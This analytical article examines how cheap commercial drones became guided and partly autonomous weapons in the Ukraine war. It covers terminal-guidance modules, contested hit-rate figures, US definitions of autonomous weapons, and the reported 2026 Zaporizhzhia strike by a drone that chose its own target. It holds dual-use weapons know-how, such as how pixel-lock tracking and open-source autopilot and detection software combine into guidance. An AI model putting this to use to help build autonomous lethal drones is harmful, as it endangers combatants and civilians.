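# Commercial drones and the spread of lethal autonomy in the Ukraine war

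## How cheap drone parts became guided weapons

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both turned small commercial drones into weapons. The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that a pilot flies using a live video feed, often straight into its target. Workshops build FPV drones for a few hundred dollars each, largely from parts that hobbyists also buy. Since about 2023, engineers have added small computers that can steer the drone through the end of its flight and, in a few reported cases, choose what it attacks. These weapons have prompted debate about who can now carry out precise attacks and how much of the decision to attack has passed from people to machines.

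### What precision used to cost

An army that wanted to destroy a distant tank or bunker traditionally fired many shells at the area around it. A precision strike instead hits a chosen point or object. Expensive missiles have had terminal guidance for such strikes since the 1970s, according to *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones*, a late 2024 Wall Street Journal article copied on the trade site UAS Vision. Terminal guidance automatically steers a missile in the last part of its flight toward a target that a person has already chosen.

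Soviet planners thought precision weapons as consequential for war as nuclear arms had been, according to *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI. But the munitions were so costly and complex that every force had to ration them among targets. "None of this is new. The difference is the price," said Lorenz Meier, founder of the drone-software company Auterion, of the guidance now going into small drones, in an article republished by UAS Vision.

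Analysts say the result is a democratization of precision strike, in which poor states and armed groups can now carry out accurate attacks once reserved for rich states. In July 2023, *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (2023) already described Ukrainian drone software as "democratizing the lethality of unmanned warfare". Kirichenko (2024), in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, argued that accessible drones let smaller nations disrupt operations that large, well-funded forces used to dominate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists "affordable precise mass", a newer name for much the same idea, among the trends now changing war.

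Some specialists accept that drones are cheap but not that they have transformed warfare. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones had not fundamentally altered the character of war and would not decide who wins this one. Bronk and Watling complain that writers on the subject tend to describe a quadcopter costing around $2,500 and then credit it with abilities that are unlikely to be viable below about $80,000. They also count the support a drone needs as part of the weapon, including trained crews, flight planning, intelligence on air defences, and engineers who update the software and radios every six to twelve weeks. A poor army or an armed group can buy the drone far more easily than that support, so a low unit price does not by itself show that drones have transformed warfare.

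### From camera drones to jammed drones

Soldiers used the first small drones of the war mostly to find targets and correct artillery fire, not to attack. They bought camera drones such as the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. This was already a cheap way to make artillery more precise, because a gun crew that can watch its shells land needs fewer of them. Using drones this way was also easy, and a drone commander whom Kirichenko interviewed remembered the early months as disorganized, with soldiers launching from practically anywhere.

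FPV drones came next. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, out of roughly 2 million drones of all kinds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Much of the early supply bypassed the state. A Ukrainian officer said in February 2024 that volunteers or the units themselves had provided 90 percent of the FPV drones. The same basic craft can crash into a target, drop a bomb and return, scout, or relay another drone's signal.

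An FPV drone is much harder to fly than a Mavic, which Ukrainian soldiers call the "iphone of drones" because it stabilizes itself. The FPV pilot controls tilt, turn and power by hand, under stress, and CSIS reports that the signal can arrive two to three seconds late. That delay alone may make an attack on a fast vehicle fail. Russian countermeasures made it even harder to hit a target.

Those countermeasures were chiefly jamming, which uses radio interference to cut a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation. A jammer broadcasts on the drone's frequencies at much higher power, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a few hundred metres, and use larger installations to disrupt whole stretches of front. The small ones are especially damaging because they break the link in the final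 approach, when the pilot most needs it. Kirichenko notes that one Ukrainian brigade lost all its video feeds in May 2024, during a Russian offensive near Kharkiv. Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, the signal often fails when a drone descends behind a hill or a building.

Both armies tried several ways to counter jamming. Some radios hop between frequencies, some crews send up a second drone to relay the signal, and some Russian drones trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Autonomy also offered a solution, because if a drone can finish the attack without its pilot, cutting the link late in the flight does not stop it. Ukrainian technologists recognised this as early as 2023, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026), and by July 2023 Ukrainian companies were developing software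 that could stay locked on a preselected target despite interference.

Large-scale use came more slowly. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 amounted to about 0.5% of that year's production. In September 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy Drone and the guidance company The Fourth Law announced mass production of FPV drones with built-in terminal guidance, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law and therefore a supplier of this technology, expected most frontline drones to have something similar within six to nine months. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after its operator has picked one, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

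### The layers of the weapon

A guided FPV drone combines several components, most of which have civilian uses and suppliers. The airframe carries the motors and battery. The autopilot is software that keeps the drone level and can fly it along a planned route. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and sends back video from its camera. On a guided drone, the camera also feeds an onboard computer running software that finds or follows objects in the picture.

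Much of the software is open source, so anyone may download, use and alter it. The Ukrainian company ZIR System builds on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for unmanned vehicles. The Fourth Law's image recognition uses YOLO ("you only look once"), an open-source program for detecting objects in images, according to DroneXL (2026). Azhnyuk himself came from consumer technology. Before the invasion he ran Petcube, which sold cameras that let people watch and play with their pets from a distance. The hardware is ordinary too. Vyriy's early guidance software ran on a tiny off-the-shelf computer, and the company bought its motors and cameras from China.

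The computer and its software, sometimes with a camera, make up an autonomy module, an add-on that gives an existing drone a function such as terminal guidance. CSIS describes typical modules as smaller than a bar of soap, and one widely used model costs $50 to $100. A module has advantages over a new weapon. Its maker can concentrate on a single function and sell the module to many drone manufacturers, who already have factories and customers. The army can keep the drones it owns. When the enemy adapts, engineers can replace only the software, which matters in a war where Bronk and Watling consider the airframe the "least important component".

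CSIS calls the hardware changes needed for installation relatively simple, but reports that fitting ZIR's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. That is still fast for weapons procurement.

Training data does not spread as easily as the open-source layers, which are available to nearly anyone. Recognition software learns from labelled pictures, and Fedir Martynov, who heads an innovation hub at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, told Kirichenko that the bottleneck was footage of moving tanks and troops, not the algorithm. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has built a large labelled collection of battlefield images and lets vetted companies train their software on parts of it. Developers also encrypt the finished programs, because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. The battlefield data that makes recognition reliable belongs mostly to the armies fighting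 this war, but ZIR trained its software on openly available data, which suggests that an outsider could get at least part of the way to reliable recognition.

### How terminal guidance works

An attack with terminal guidance begins like any other FPV flight. The pilot steers toward the area, searches the video and finds, say, a truck. The pilot then places it in a marked part of the screen and flips a switch. From then on, the software treats that patch of the image as the target.

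The camera delivers a rapid series of still frames. In each frame, the software searches for the patch that best matches the target as it appeared a moment earlier, a technique developers call pixel-lock. If the target has moved left in the picture, the software sends the flight controls a correction to turn the drone left. The next frame shows the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second until impact. In The Fourth Law's version, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network (a program that has learned from examples) keeps redrawing the target's outline as it grows in the frame.

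Once a drone has locked on to its target, it no longer needs a radio link. If it locks on outside a jammer's range, it can fly through the interference, or drop behind a hill where the pilot's signal can't reach. The automatic phase is short, though reports of its distance vary. For one module, DroneXL gives both a newspaper's figure of about 400 yards and the manufacturer's 500 metres, and other makers advertise a kilometre. This phase is also the hardest part of the flying, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones that automate such functions in half an hour to a day. Skilled pilots are scarcer than drones, so this may matter as much as the price for the democratization claim.

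A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law test its system on an old Lada. A green marker on the screen turned red, the drone dived at the car by itself, and just before impact the operator took back control and aborted, which was possible because the link was working. Under heavy jamming, which engineers designed the module to handle, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack after switching control to the module, even if a civilian walks into view.

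Terminal guidance does not protect the earlier part of the flight from jamming, because the pilot still needs live video to find a target. Vyriy's founder, Oleksiy Babenko, reported that Russian forces had begun jamming the video signal before the handover to the guidance system. One common module partly addresses this with a kind of cruise control, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed zone but does not find targets.

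The lock itself can fail because the software relies only on the picture. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and coarse analogue images give it less to match. Developers told CSIS that their software can recognize targets up to 2 kilometres away in ideal conditions but averages about 1 kilometre in combat. A simple tracker follows only a pattern of light and dark, without recognizing what the object is. When a vehicle passes behind trees or under netting, that pattern disappears, and the software may lose the target or settle on something nearby that resembles it.

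Recognition software is trained to identify categories of object, which helps it find a lost target again but also means decoys can fool it. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS reports that the software can distinguish some decoys from real targets, but also lists decoys among its main unsolved problems. The reported weakness deserves more weight because most of the evidence comes from interviews with officials and manufacturers. Even with a good lock, the drone is accurate only to within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

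### Three degrees of autonomy

CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of "autonomous" and that Ukrainian sources apply the word to almost any unmanned craft with some automatic function. This section separates three degrees of autonomy by what the machine does without a person.

The most modest form of autonomy is navigation without satellites. Long-range attack drones must cross a belt of jamming some 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, where satellite positioning is unreliable. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing what the camera sees with stored satellite images and terrain data. People choose the destination. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has struck many Russian oil refineries, described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, and pilots still flew the drone's final approach mainly by hand.

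Terminal guidance is the next degree. A person picks the object and the machine carries out the approach.

With machine target selection, the weapon chooses what to attack within limits that people set before launch, such as an area on the map and a list of target types. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* cites a June 2026 report in New Scientist that Ukraine had tried this about two years earlier. Quadcopters flew toward the front, switched into a mode called "Terminator", and then searched for and attacked targets without supervision.

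The most widely used standard for these differences is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which binds only the American military. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that this wording, from January 2023, is almost unchanged from the 2012 version, which ended with "a human operator". A weapon that meets this definition still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can abort its attack, but the department labels it "operator-supervised".

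The department's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) explicitly includes terminal guidance in this category, provided that the operator still decides which targets to attack. Navigating without satellites does not make a weapon autonomous either, because the weapon is only finding its way to a target, such as a refinery, that has already been chosen. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, also seem to have been semi-autonomous, since operators chose the final targets on their screens.

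Machine target selection falls on the other side because the glossary defines a "specific target group" as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a general class or even a single model of tank. A drone told to attack any tank in a given area is therefore selecting its own targets in the department's sense, however small the area and even if the drone cannot take off or navigate by itself. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* uses a stricter definition, under which a single weapon must navigate, detect, select and strike, and partly for that reason concludes that none exists.

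Real cases can still be hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends drones against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks. A 2026 White House memorandum on military AI has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

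The wording of the definitions creates a harder problem. An autonomous weapon is defined by what the system "can" do, while a semi-autonomous one is defined by what its makers and users intend. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, though its users have a person approve each attack. Two identical drones could therefore fall into different categories because their crews follow different rules. An investigator who recovers the computer from a wreck may learn what the software was able to do without learning who or what chose the target.

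## What combat figures show about accuracy, cost and casualties

By most published estimates, drones accounted for well over half of the war's casualties and equipment losses by 2025. These estimates come mainly from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who do not all count the same thing. Drones' share of losses is also a different measure from their hit rate, the number of hits divided by the number of attempts.

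### Who counted the losses

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, attributes 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to tactical drones, the short-range types that frontline units fly. Watling and Reynolds, the RUSI researchers who wrote it, visited five Ukrainian brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025. They describe the paper as field notes and "not an academic study", so the figure probably reflects what Ukrainian units believed about Russian losses.

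The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) gives the same range as RUSI for 2025 but applies it to losses in all categories. It compares this with the earlier war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones caused about 45% of losses of armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences. Ifri's figure only weakly supports RUSI's, because the two estimates cover different things and may draw on the same Ukrainian sources.

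The most quoted casualty figure comes from Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), which reported that drones' share of casualties had risen from under 10% in 2022 to "up to 80%" in 2025. Reuters was citing an estimate by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for Ifri supported by a NATO command. They used open sources, technical data and interviews with soldiers, companies and officials. The 80% figure is a maximum, not an average.

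An inaccurate weapon can still cause most of an army's losses if the enemy uses enough of it. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) puts the 2025 output of FPV drones at around 2 million in Russia and closer to 3 million in Ukraine. If only 15% of the Ukrainian drones hit something, there would still be about 450,000 hits in a year. Drones' share of losses also rises when other weapons fire less. Attribution may favour drones too, because FPV drones, unlike shells, film their own attacks. When a drone stops a vehicle and artillery then destroys it, either weapon could be credited with the loss.

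Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Taken literally, these figures mean that a member of a drone unit causes about sixteen times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere in the force. But many of those other soldiers hold trenches, drive supplies or treat the wounded, and the drone crews could not work without them.

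### Hit rates at the front

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024 and recorded its results. In an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, Jajcay reported that 43% of the team's sorties hit their intended target. This rate counts only flights, so it excludes attacks the team called off before take-off, for example because of bad weather. It also covers only one team, though few other published figures come from someone who logged failures as well as hits.

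Ukrainian operators gave CSIS lower figures. They said most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10–15%, and even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30–50%. The success rate of Jajcay's team is within the range for highly skilled pilots. Videos cannot show which figure is typical, because both armies post almost nothing but successes. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), the full report behind Pettyjohn's argument, uses such footage only to show that a type of drone attacked a type of target, not to judge how often it succeeds.

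CSIS claims that terminal guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do what previously took eight or nine. CSIS also calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is true only if the starting point is 20%. From 10%, it would be seven- or eightfold. The figures look like rounded impressions from interviews, and some of the people interviewed make guidance modules.

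The meaning of the 70–80% rate also depends on which attempts it counts. A pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find a target before the module can take over, and some drones crash or lose their video on the way. CSIS's term, "target engagement success rate", could cover all launches, including those failures, or only drones that locked on. If half the drones launched reached lock-on and three-quarters of those hit, the rate would be 37.5% of all launches but 75% of drones that locked on.

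The same problem affects the hit rate advertised for the Bumblebee, an attack quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to DroneXL, a sales pamphlet advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70% "via autonomous terminal guidance". That wording suggests that the rate covers only attacks in which the guidance took over, not all launches. The pamphlet also cites more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, which would be a respectable sample, but the maker has not published how many of them ended in a hit.

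Better crews may also have received the guided drones first. For *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), the New York Times reporter C.J. Chivers watched a Bumblebee crew from the Khartia Brigade, one of Ukraine's most sophisticated units. NORDA Dynamics distributed its widely used guidance module to FPV teams that were collaborating with it. If such teams already hit 30–50% of the time without a module, a rise to 70–80% would multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. That would still be valuable, but much of the reported gain would come from comparing good crews with average ones.

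The choice of targets could bias the figures in the other direction. The crew in Chivers's account sent a Bumblebee to attack a warehouse only after Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. It lost its signal during the dive but still hit the building, although nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers. If commanders save guided drones for targets that ordinary ones have failed to hit, the reported rates understate the advantage of guidance. None of these sources breaks down the targets in a way that would show which bias is larger.

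Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. This seems to contradict CSIS, but both could be right. The software may be less accurate than a good pilot with a clear video link but more accurate than a pilot who has just lost the picture. If so, a module's value would depend on how much jamming the drone meets, and no single hit rate would apply along the whole front.

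Use of the technology has spread since most of these figures appeared. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that strike supply routes farther behind the front followed in 2026. Axe argues that guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the success rate of the Hornet, one of the newer types and also from Schmidt's venture, above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian analyst has little reason to promote a Ukrainian weapon but may want to alarm Russian commanders, and cannot easily count the Hornets that crashed unseen.

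### What a hit costs

A simple calculation shows why even a modest improvement in hit rate could justify the module. It assumes that an FPV drone costs an illustrative $500, that the module costs $100, the top of the range CSIS gives for one common model, and that one drone's result does not change the next drone's chances. If each launch has a probability *p* of hitting, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, and the chance that three drones score at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

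| Case | Hit rate, all launches | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | At least one hit from three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module, typical crew | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 | 39% |
| No module, skilled crew | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 | 78% |
| Module, half the drones lost before lock-on | 37.5% | 2.7 | $1,600 | 76% |
| Module, 75% of all launches hit | 75% | 1.3 | $800 | 98% |

The module adds a fifth to the price of the drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth. A typical crew would need to go from 15% to above 18%, and a skilled crew from 40% to above 48%. For typical crews at least, the module would therefore be worth its price even if the true hit rate were far below the 70–80% that CSIS claims. In the table, a skilled pilot without a module can do slightly better than a guided drone if half of the guided drones never reach lock-on.

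The weakest assumption is that each drone's chance of hitting is independent of the others'. A jammer that brings down the first drone will probably bring down an identical second one. Suppose that half of all targets have jammers that stop every unguided drone, and that drones hit the other half 30% of the time. The average hit rate is still 15%, but three drones sent at a random target have a 33% chance of at least one hit, instead of 39%. Sending more of the same drone at a jammed target achieves nothing, and a different kind of drone is much more useful there than one would expect from the averages.

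A hit may not destroy the target. FPV drones carry small charges, and CNAS found that they disable large vehicles more often than they destroy them, leaving artillery or aircraft to destroy the disabled vehicles. DroneXL reports that in April 2025 a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee hit it and stopped only after a second hit. If a target needs two hits, the number of drones and the cost double in every row of the table.

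The price of the drone also leaves out the crews and planners that Bronk and Watling count as part of the weapon. Planners need intelligence on air defences, weather data, surveys of radio interference and the locations of friendly drones, and some of this support is highly classified. Drones are also most effective when different types work together in layers. Bronk and Watling would therefore put most types in specialist units instead of distributing them across the army. They also expect massed drones to be less efficient against a force that prepares for them, which would further raise the cost of each hit.

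### Long-range drones against air defences

Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres cost much more than FPV drones. A longer range requires more fuel, which requires a larger airframe, which needs more power and so still more fuel. Ukraine's long-range attack drones cost between $20,000 and $80,000 each, according to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025). When Ukraine launches 100 to 150 of them at a well-protected target, around 10 get through. Because their warheads are small, those that get through often cause negligible damage that Russia can quickly repair.

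At those prices, each drone that arrives has cost between $200,000 and $1.2 million. RUSI took the salvo figures from interviews with Ukrainian officers in October 2025. It also used data from Ukraine's armed forces showing that under 10% of all munitions in the strike campaign reached a target. The figures are more believable because armies rarely exaggerate their own failures, although Ukrainian officers may want to persuade allies to send better weapons.

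More expensive precision weapons have also become less effective. RUSI reports that the hit rate for GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket that Ukraine first received in 2022, fell from close to 70% that year to around 30% in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 it was often close to 8%, because Russian air defence crews had learned to track and shoot down the rockets. Good intelligence and electronic warfare could raise the rate again, but only with slower preparation. The high hit rates now reported for terminal guidance may also fall once Russian forces adapt to it.

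Russia has had somewhat more success with its Shaheds, the best-known long-range one-way attack drones. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, or about 17%, the third-highest monthly rate that year. Russia also launches decoys to distract and exhaust air defences, and any decoys included in the count lower the hit rate without making the armed drones less accurate. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October. Drones that escape the defences can still crash or miss, so not all of the remaining 20% were hits.

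These attacks can be useful even with a low hit rate. Ukraine has become good at finding undefended sites where a small warhead can start a large fire, such as oil facilities, and Russia has too many potential targets to protect them all. Ukraine can also use massed drones to exhaust the defenders' missiles before it sends cruise missiles or larger drones along the same route. RUSI found that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it could make them. In the RUSI Journal, Plichta criticizes earlier scholars for assuming that defenders can easily shoot drones down, and argues that Ukraine's one-way attack drones can have a strategic effect on the defender. A poor state can therefore afford long-range precision strikes on undefended targets, but striking defended ones is still expensive.

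### Evolution or revolution

CNAS and Zagorodnyuk draw opposite conclusions from this record, partly because they looked at different periods. The CNAS report's history of the war ends in August 2023. It describes drones as mostly under human control, rarely networked and too small to have more than local effects. Each army also copied the other's innovations quickly, so neither gained a decisive edge. Pettyjohn considered reconnaissance more important than drone strikes, and artillery more powerful than even large numbers of small drones. But the report leaves open the possibility of a real revolution once drones become more autonomous and better connected.

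By April 2026, Zagorodnyuk thought that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. The essay uses this military term to mean that new technology creates new ways of fighting and forces armies to reorganize around them. The test is whether old methods stop working, not whether drones replace every other weapon, and Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine still needs artillery and armour. The stronger evidence for a revolution concerns movement and control of the air. An army can keep enemy jets away and still have no control over the small drones flying a hundred metres above its troops.

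Frontline reporting supports part of this argument. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his T-72 now stays hidden under netting and serves as static artillery. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says small infantry assaults have largely replaced attacks led by armour. Hit rates don't measure this effect, because a tank that never leaves cover counts as neither a hit nor a miss. But Lee thinks it is too soon to write off tanks, which armies still use in towns and bad weather, and he expects some new technology to make movement possible again.

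The two sides disagree more sharply about what other countries should do. Zagorodnyuk wants Western armies to rethink doctrines that assume control of the air. Bronk warns them against depending on drones as Ukraine does, and says in BFBS Forces News' *Western militaries should not rely heavily on drones like Ukraine, Rusi says* that drones are "not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". The casualty shares don't settle this disagreement, because they come from a war between two armies with millions of drones and no control of the air. An army with a strong air force might fight quite differently.

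### Precision and civilians

An FPV drone pilot watches the target on live video until impact, whereas a distant gun crew may never see where its shell lands. In principle, this should make it easier to spare civilians. ISW accepts this reasoning but reports that Russian FPV drones hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that the tactics used in southern Ukraine amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

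In international law, a crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The inquiry's conclusion therefore concerns a pattern of attacks on civilians rather than stray drones. Live video also makes it harder for a pilot to claim that a strike was a mistake, because the pilot could see who was there.

The finding undermines the assumption that greater accuracy by itself protects civilians. Accuracy reduces the harm from missed shots, but it also lets a pilot pursue a particular person. Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian soldier, told Reuters that an FPV drone followed him and two comrades into a building where they had taken cover. A pilot could chase a civilian in the same way, and terminal guidance would help with that as much as with an attack on a tank. The finding does not establish whether FPV drones kill more civilians than shelling of the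 same towns would, because that comparison would require counts of attacks and deaths for both weapons.

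## What wreckage and field reports show about machine target selection

For most of the war, a person has chosen what each drone attacks, even when software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Researchers who looked for machine target selection before the summer of 2026 found tests and unconfirmed claims, but no routine use. That summer, Ukrainian officials presented wreckage of Russian drones that they said had picked their own targets, and a former Ukrainian defence minister said Ukraine was testing such weapons too.

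### Assessments before the summer of 2026

In 2024, CNAS described drones as mostly under human control. In early 2025, CSIS found much more automation, but concluded from dozens of interviews that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain". The main obstacle to further autonomy was that the technology was still unreliable, for example in bad weather or against camouflaged targets. People remotely controlled the machines even in Ukraine's most ambitious experiment, a December 2024 attack on Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi that used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry.

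The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. Its evidence included footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested similar guidance for almost two years still called it "raw".

The same assessment contains an apparent exception. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. It carried a Jetson, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. If the description is right, Russia was trying machine target selection more than a year before the case that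 made the practice famous. The institute's conclusion would still hold, because 50 drones a day is a tiny share of the thousands the two armies launch.

After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press still found no fully autonomous weapon in 2026, though its definition was strict. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said both armies already had the capability but did not use it widely. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, however, said the "automatic decision-making component" was still missing. The developer may have meant that the technology worked in tests, and Stepanenko that it had not appeared in combat.

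New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a bolder claim about the Ukrainian quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that they had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the trial used ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the trial.

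The claim is hard to check because, by Kokhanovskyy's own description, the drones had no video feed or other link and so sent back no record of what they attacked. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." The main public evidence is therefore the word of someone who makes the drones. His company has not repeated the trial. An academic quoted by the technology site Tom's Hardware inferred that the trial must have shown the military value of keeping people involved, but legal limits could also explain why the company stopped.

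Accounts of Ukraine's limits on AI targeting differ. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which cannot be literally true because Ukraine openly buys terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people, and reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax it.

### The Zaporizhzhia attack

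On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing Molniya, was flying in a group of about six.

The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating without a pilot and that its software chose the final target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas that struck the city. In their account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. As it approached, the drone searched for a kind of object its software had been trained to recognize,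 such as a propane tank, and attacked it.

The investigators first noticed that the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This rules out a pilot steering by radio, but not a pilot using a fibre-optic cable or a drone flying to fixed coordinates. Ukrainian air defence officials added that none of the drones in the group transmitted radio signals, which supports the same conclusion with evidence from the fatal drone's own flight and not only from wreckage.

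Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. These computers cost a few hundred dollars and have many civilian uses in robotics. A Jetson can run software that selects targets, but it can also run software for navigation or terminal guidance. The computers also held terrain images for navigating without satellites, but these do not show whether a person or software chose the target.

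The recognition code is the most important clue. The drone's computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognize and attack. On a piloted drone, similar software might only outline possible targets on the pilot's screen. The case for machine target selection therefore depends on both the code and the lack of a link to a pilot, since neither would be enough alone.

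The reporters could confirm only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia identified the model from the photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Meduza notes that the newspaper's article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. Ukrainian officials and experts are the only source for the radio silence, the reading of the code and the match between the fatal drone and the other two.

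Those officials have an interest in exposing Russian weapons, especially ones that contain American parts. But Ukraine had already found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer and no antenna, before 6 July, so the investigators did not invent the explanation after the deaths to make the attack look worse.

The drone also missed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was its failure to avoid the building, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have killed the same people in the same way. The code may show what the drone was supposed to look for, but only a flight record could show whether it had already selected a tank when it crashed.

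Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. The test drones of May 2025 cast doubt on some later accounts, which described the attack more broadly as Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone.

### Whether the machine chose the target

People reportedly chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and the software was supposed to choose an object within it. Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target was the station or the object.

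If the target was a propane tank, the drone selected it. The operators had specified only a place and a kind of object, and under the US Defense Department's directive, a general class of object does not count as a specific target that a person has chosen. Nobody could check the choice or cancel the attack because there was no link to the drone. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, took this view, telling The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike."

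If the target was the gas station, people selected it and the software chose only the point of impact. The Molniya would then resemble older homing weapons such as radar-guided anti-ship missiles, which for decades have flown to a patch of sea, switched on a seeker and homed in on a ship they found there. The directive counts some homing weapons as semi-autonomous even if they lock on after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the target the operator selected.

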